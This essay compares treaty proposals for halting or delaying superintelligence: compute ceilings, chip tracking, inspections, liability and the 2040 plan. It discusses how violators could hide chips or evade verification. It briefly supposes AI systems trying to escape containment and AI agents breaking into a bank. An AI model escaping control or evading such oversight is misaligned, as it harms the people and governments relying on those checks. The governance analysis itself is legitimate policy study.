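To keep the ceiling effective, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods that spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would monitor or ban this research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

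Governments have restricted knowledge before. A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapons secret by default. Under the MIRI draft, officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They also point to a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and suggest that AI researchers who lose their jobs might need similar help.

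This ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could look for a new approach to AI. Even an imperfectly enforced ban would slow progress, however. If it reduced the yearly improvement from 3-fold to 1.3-fold, effective compute under a fixed ceiling would grow 2.2-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. Developers would need about 22 years to legally reach the equivalent of System A. But one breakthrough could undo much of this slowdown. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

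### Finding the chips

The treaty would track chips, which are easier to find than ideas. Each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a facility open to inspectors. Private owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small cluster kept outside the system could not easily be used to break the ban. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, which looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones.

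Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than ordinary use does, so connecting them with slow cables would let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. If each chip did 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 hidden chips would take about 24 years to match the compute used for System B, and 10,000 would take 2.4 years. Anyone violating the treaty would therefore need much better training methods, many hidden sites or a long time.

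The rules for surprise inspections are weaker. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and the article on inspections doesn't exclude the suspected country from the vote, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The MIRI draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council object. Under the MIRI draft, each country would still have its own satellites and spies, and whistleblowers could get asylum.

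Verification has also become harder than the authors assumed. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research. A treaty signed in late 2026 would leave such models running, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for banned research, which might look much like ordinary programming.

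### Aguirre's exception for tools

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. His plan would also limit any AI system to running at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the full capacity of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report the compute used for any model above 10^25 operations. China and the United States would have to agree to the caps, and other countries would join them.

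Below the caps, Aguirre's strictest rules apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by proving that its system was controllable. Developers of systems that lack one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary liability, under which they pay for harm if they were at fault. Examples include self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general, and highly intelligent general systems that only answer questions and so are not autonomous.

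Liability gives companies a reason to build tools instead of AGI, and legislatures could introduce it quickly. But a company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale harm. He wants licensing to follow, with developers required to guarantee the safety and control of the most capable systems before developing them.

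Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and connecting it to a computer. A developer should therefore get the lighter treatment only if its customers can't easily do this.

Aguirre expects much of the enforcement to come from the chips themselves, which could block connections to unapproved chips or stop working unless their licence is renewed. He says current hardware is good enough for a first version of these controls. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around controls on current hardware, and that secure ones would take two to five years to develop. If they are right, Aguirre's plan would also need inspectors at first.

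### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the delay would work.

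The two countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep training and selling models under a shared limit on capability, which both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems would work on making superintelligence safe, inside data centres designed to contain them even if they tried to escape. Axios' *First look* reports that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights".

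This plan separates transformative AI from superintelligence more clearly than the other treaty proposals do. It would permit transformative AI on an enormous scale, and it projects yearly economic growth in double or even triple digits. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. The government would support everyone else through a dividend, starting at $25,000 a person in 2033.

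The AI Futures Project argues in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* that a longer halt would fail because the agreement would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and couldn't stop every secret project. The history of arms control supports the first reason. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

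On the second, the group estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. The time needed depends heavily on the country's training methods. If a country had 2 million chips and hid 1.5% of them, those 30,000 chips could supply as much compute as System B used in less than ten months, at the speed assumed earlier. The country would still have to discover how to build B, and would probably have to spread the chips across several sites to avoid detection.

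Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve the safety problem "an irresponsible gamble". They doubt that early AGI could solve it quickly, or that people could control a system that could. They would stop development before anyone built AGI capable of automating AI research, whereas the AI Futures Project would use such systems. The 2040 plan also depends on being able to measure AI capability, which MIRI's margin is meant to make unnecessary. If models can go from failing a test to always passing it in one generation, governments that raise the limit in steps could accidentally allow AI that surpasses the best human experts.

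*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes monitoring in detail but has no procedure for making decisions. This omission matters most when the two governments disagree about raising the limit. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires consensus for any change.

### When a ban would end

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. It doesn't say how to enforce the prohibition. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to the 2026 conference version of the draft by Scher and colleagues. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, cites a poll as evidence that this buy-in is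 missing.

Both conditions are reasonable for a public statement but too vague for a treaty. If 80% of researchers were convinced, one government could call that broad consensus and another a dangerous split. MIRI's suggested conditions are easier to check because they include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but the treaty would need to specify who judges that record. The 2040 date is only a target, and Astral Codex Ten supports waiting until 2100 if the problem takes that long.

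### Power and lost benefits

Dean Ball, who opposes regulating all of AI with one law, thinks the Statement would lead to a global body that built superintelligence itself. According to Marketing AI Institute, he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" because governments already have armies and police. MIRI's draft gives his prediction some support, since one of its suggested conditions for lifting the halt is a globally monitored development project.

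Scher and colleagues answer that the present race could leave between one and ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. That is a good argument against the race, but it doesn't justify every power in their draft. Suppose a university in Kenya wanted to train a model using just over 10^22 operations. Renting 16 H100s for a week at $2.50 an hour per chip would cost about $7,000, yet inspectors representing either the United States or China could refuse permission. A right of appeal to other countries would reduce this power without weakening the ceiling on training.

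Other critics worry about surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the 2040 plan would largely leave consumer hardware alone unless its production seemed likely to double. Governments might then have to limit sales or require chips that can't train AI. This eases the worry about personal computers, but MIRI's proposed interviews with researchers would still intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

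MIRI's draft would cause the largest loss of benefits. If System A raised consumption by 10% a year, people would forgo a 6.7-fold increase in income during a 20-year halt. The actual loss would be smaller because firms could keep adopting existing models, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades anyway. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that enjoying the growth depends on avoiding the risks. His plan would sacrifice much less than MIRI's if AI near the level of the best human experts is controllable. If it isn't, MIRI's lower ceiling is worth the larger loss.

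### Movement towards an agreement

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Amodei wants to slow development, so his position is closer to the 2040 plan than to MIRI's.

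After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name isn't evidence of a plan to regulate superintelligence separately.

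An incident channel could stop a crisis from getting worse, for instance if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, but it wouldn't limit training. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare for verification. Marsh suggests that the two countries begin by verifying each other's large data centres. He also wants the United States to build a registry of AI chips and develop equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models. He warns that delay makes a deal harder to verify, because China is making more of its own chips. These steps cost little and would help either MIRI's treaty or the 2040 plan, so governments can start before choosing between them.

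Ratification would be harder. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president couldn't impose the 2040 plan alone. Congress controls the money, courts protect the owners of data centres, and formal treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Trump also sees superintelligence as a race to be won. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose to build up to their treaty in stages.

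### Systems A and B under the treaties

| Proposal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: training | Prohibited, at 300 times the ceiling | Prohibited, at 300 times the ceiling |
| MIRI: use, if already trained | Continues under monitoring | Prohibited, if inspectors recognise B |
| Aguirre: compute caps | Within the training cap | Within the training cap |
| Aguirre: liability and licences | Lighter if A waits for instructions | Strictest, with proof of control before development |
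| 2040 plan | Allowed in monitored data centres | Not before about 2040 |

MIRI's draft treaty would stop System B without requiring anyone to distinguish it from System A, because inspectors would only have to notice that someone was using thousands of chips to train a model. It would also stop A, unless A's developer finished training it before the treaty took effect. In that case, customers could keep using A, but the developer could add at most 10^23 operations of training, one three-thousandth of what A originally took.

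Aguirre's training cap would not stop either system. If system A could act for days without instructions, its developer could sell a version that prepared a payment or contract and waited for a person to approve it. That version would preserve most of the savings in office work and avoid the strictest liability.

B's developer might try the same thing by describing B as a passive research tool that only answered questions. But if the developer's staff asked B how to build a better AI and followed its answers, B could design its successor without acting on its own. The regulator would have to refuse B a licence because of what it could help people build, even if B was passive. The speed cap wouldn't prevent this either, because if each copy of B used the full capacity of 16 H100s, about 6,000 copies could work together within the limit.

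Timing matters most under MIRI's treaty. If the developer had already trained B in secret, inspectors would find an existing model running on declared chips, which the treaty normally allows. The ban on deploying superintelligence would apply only if the inspectors could recognise B as superintelligent.
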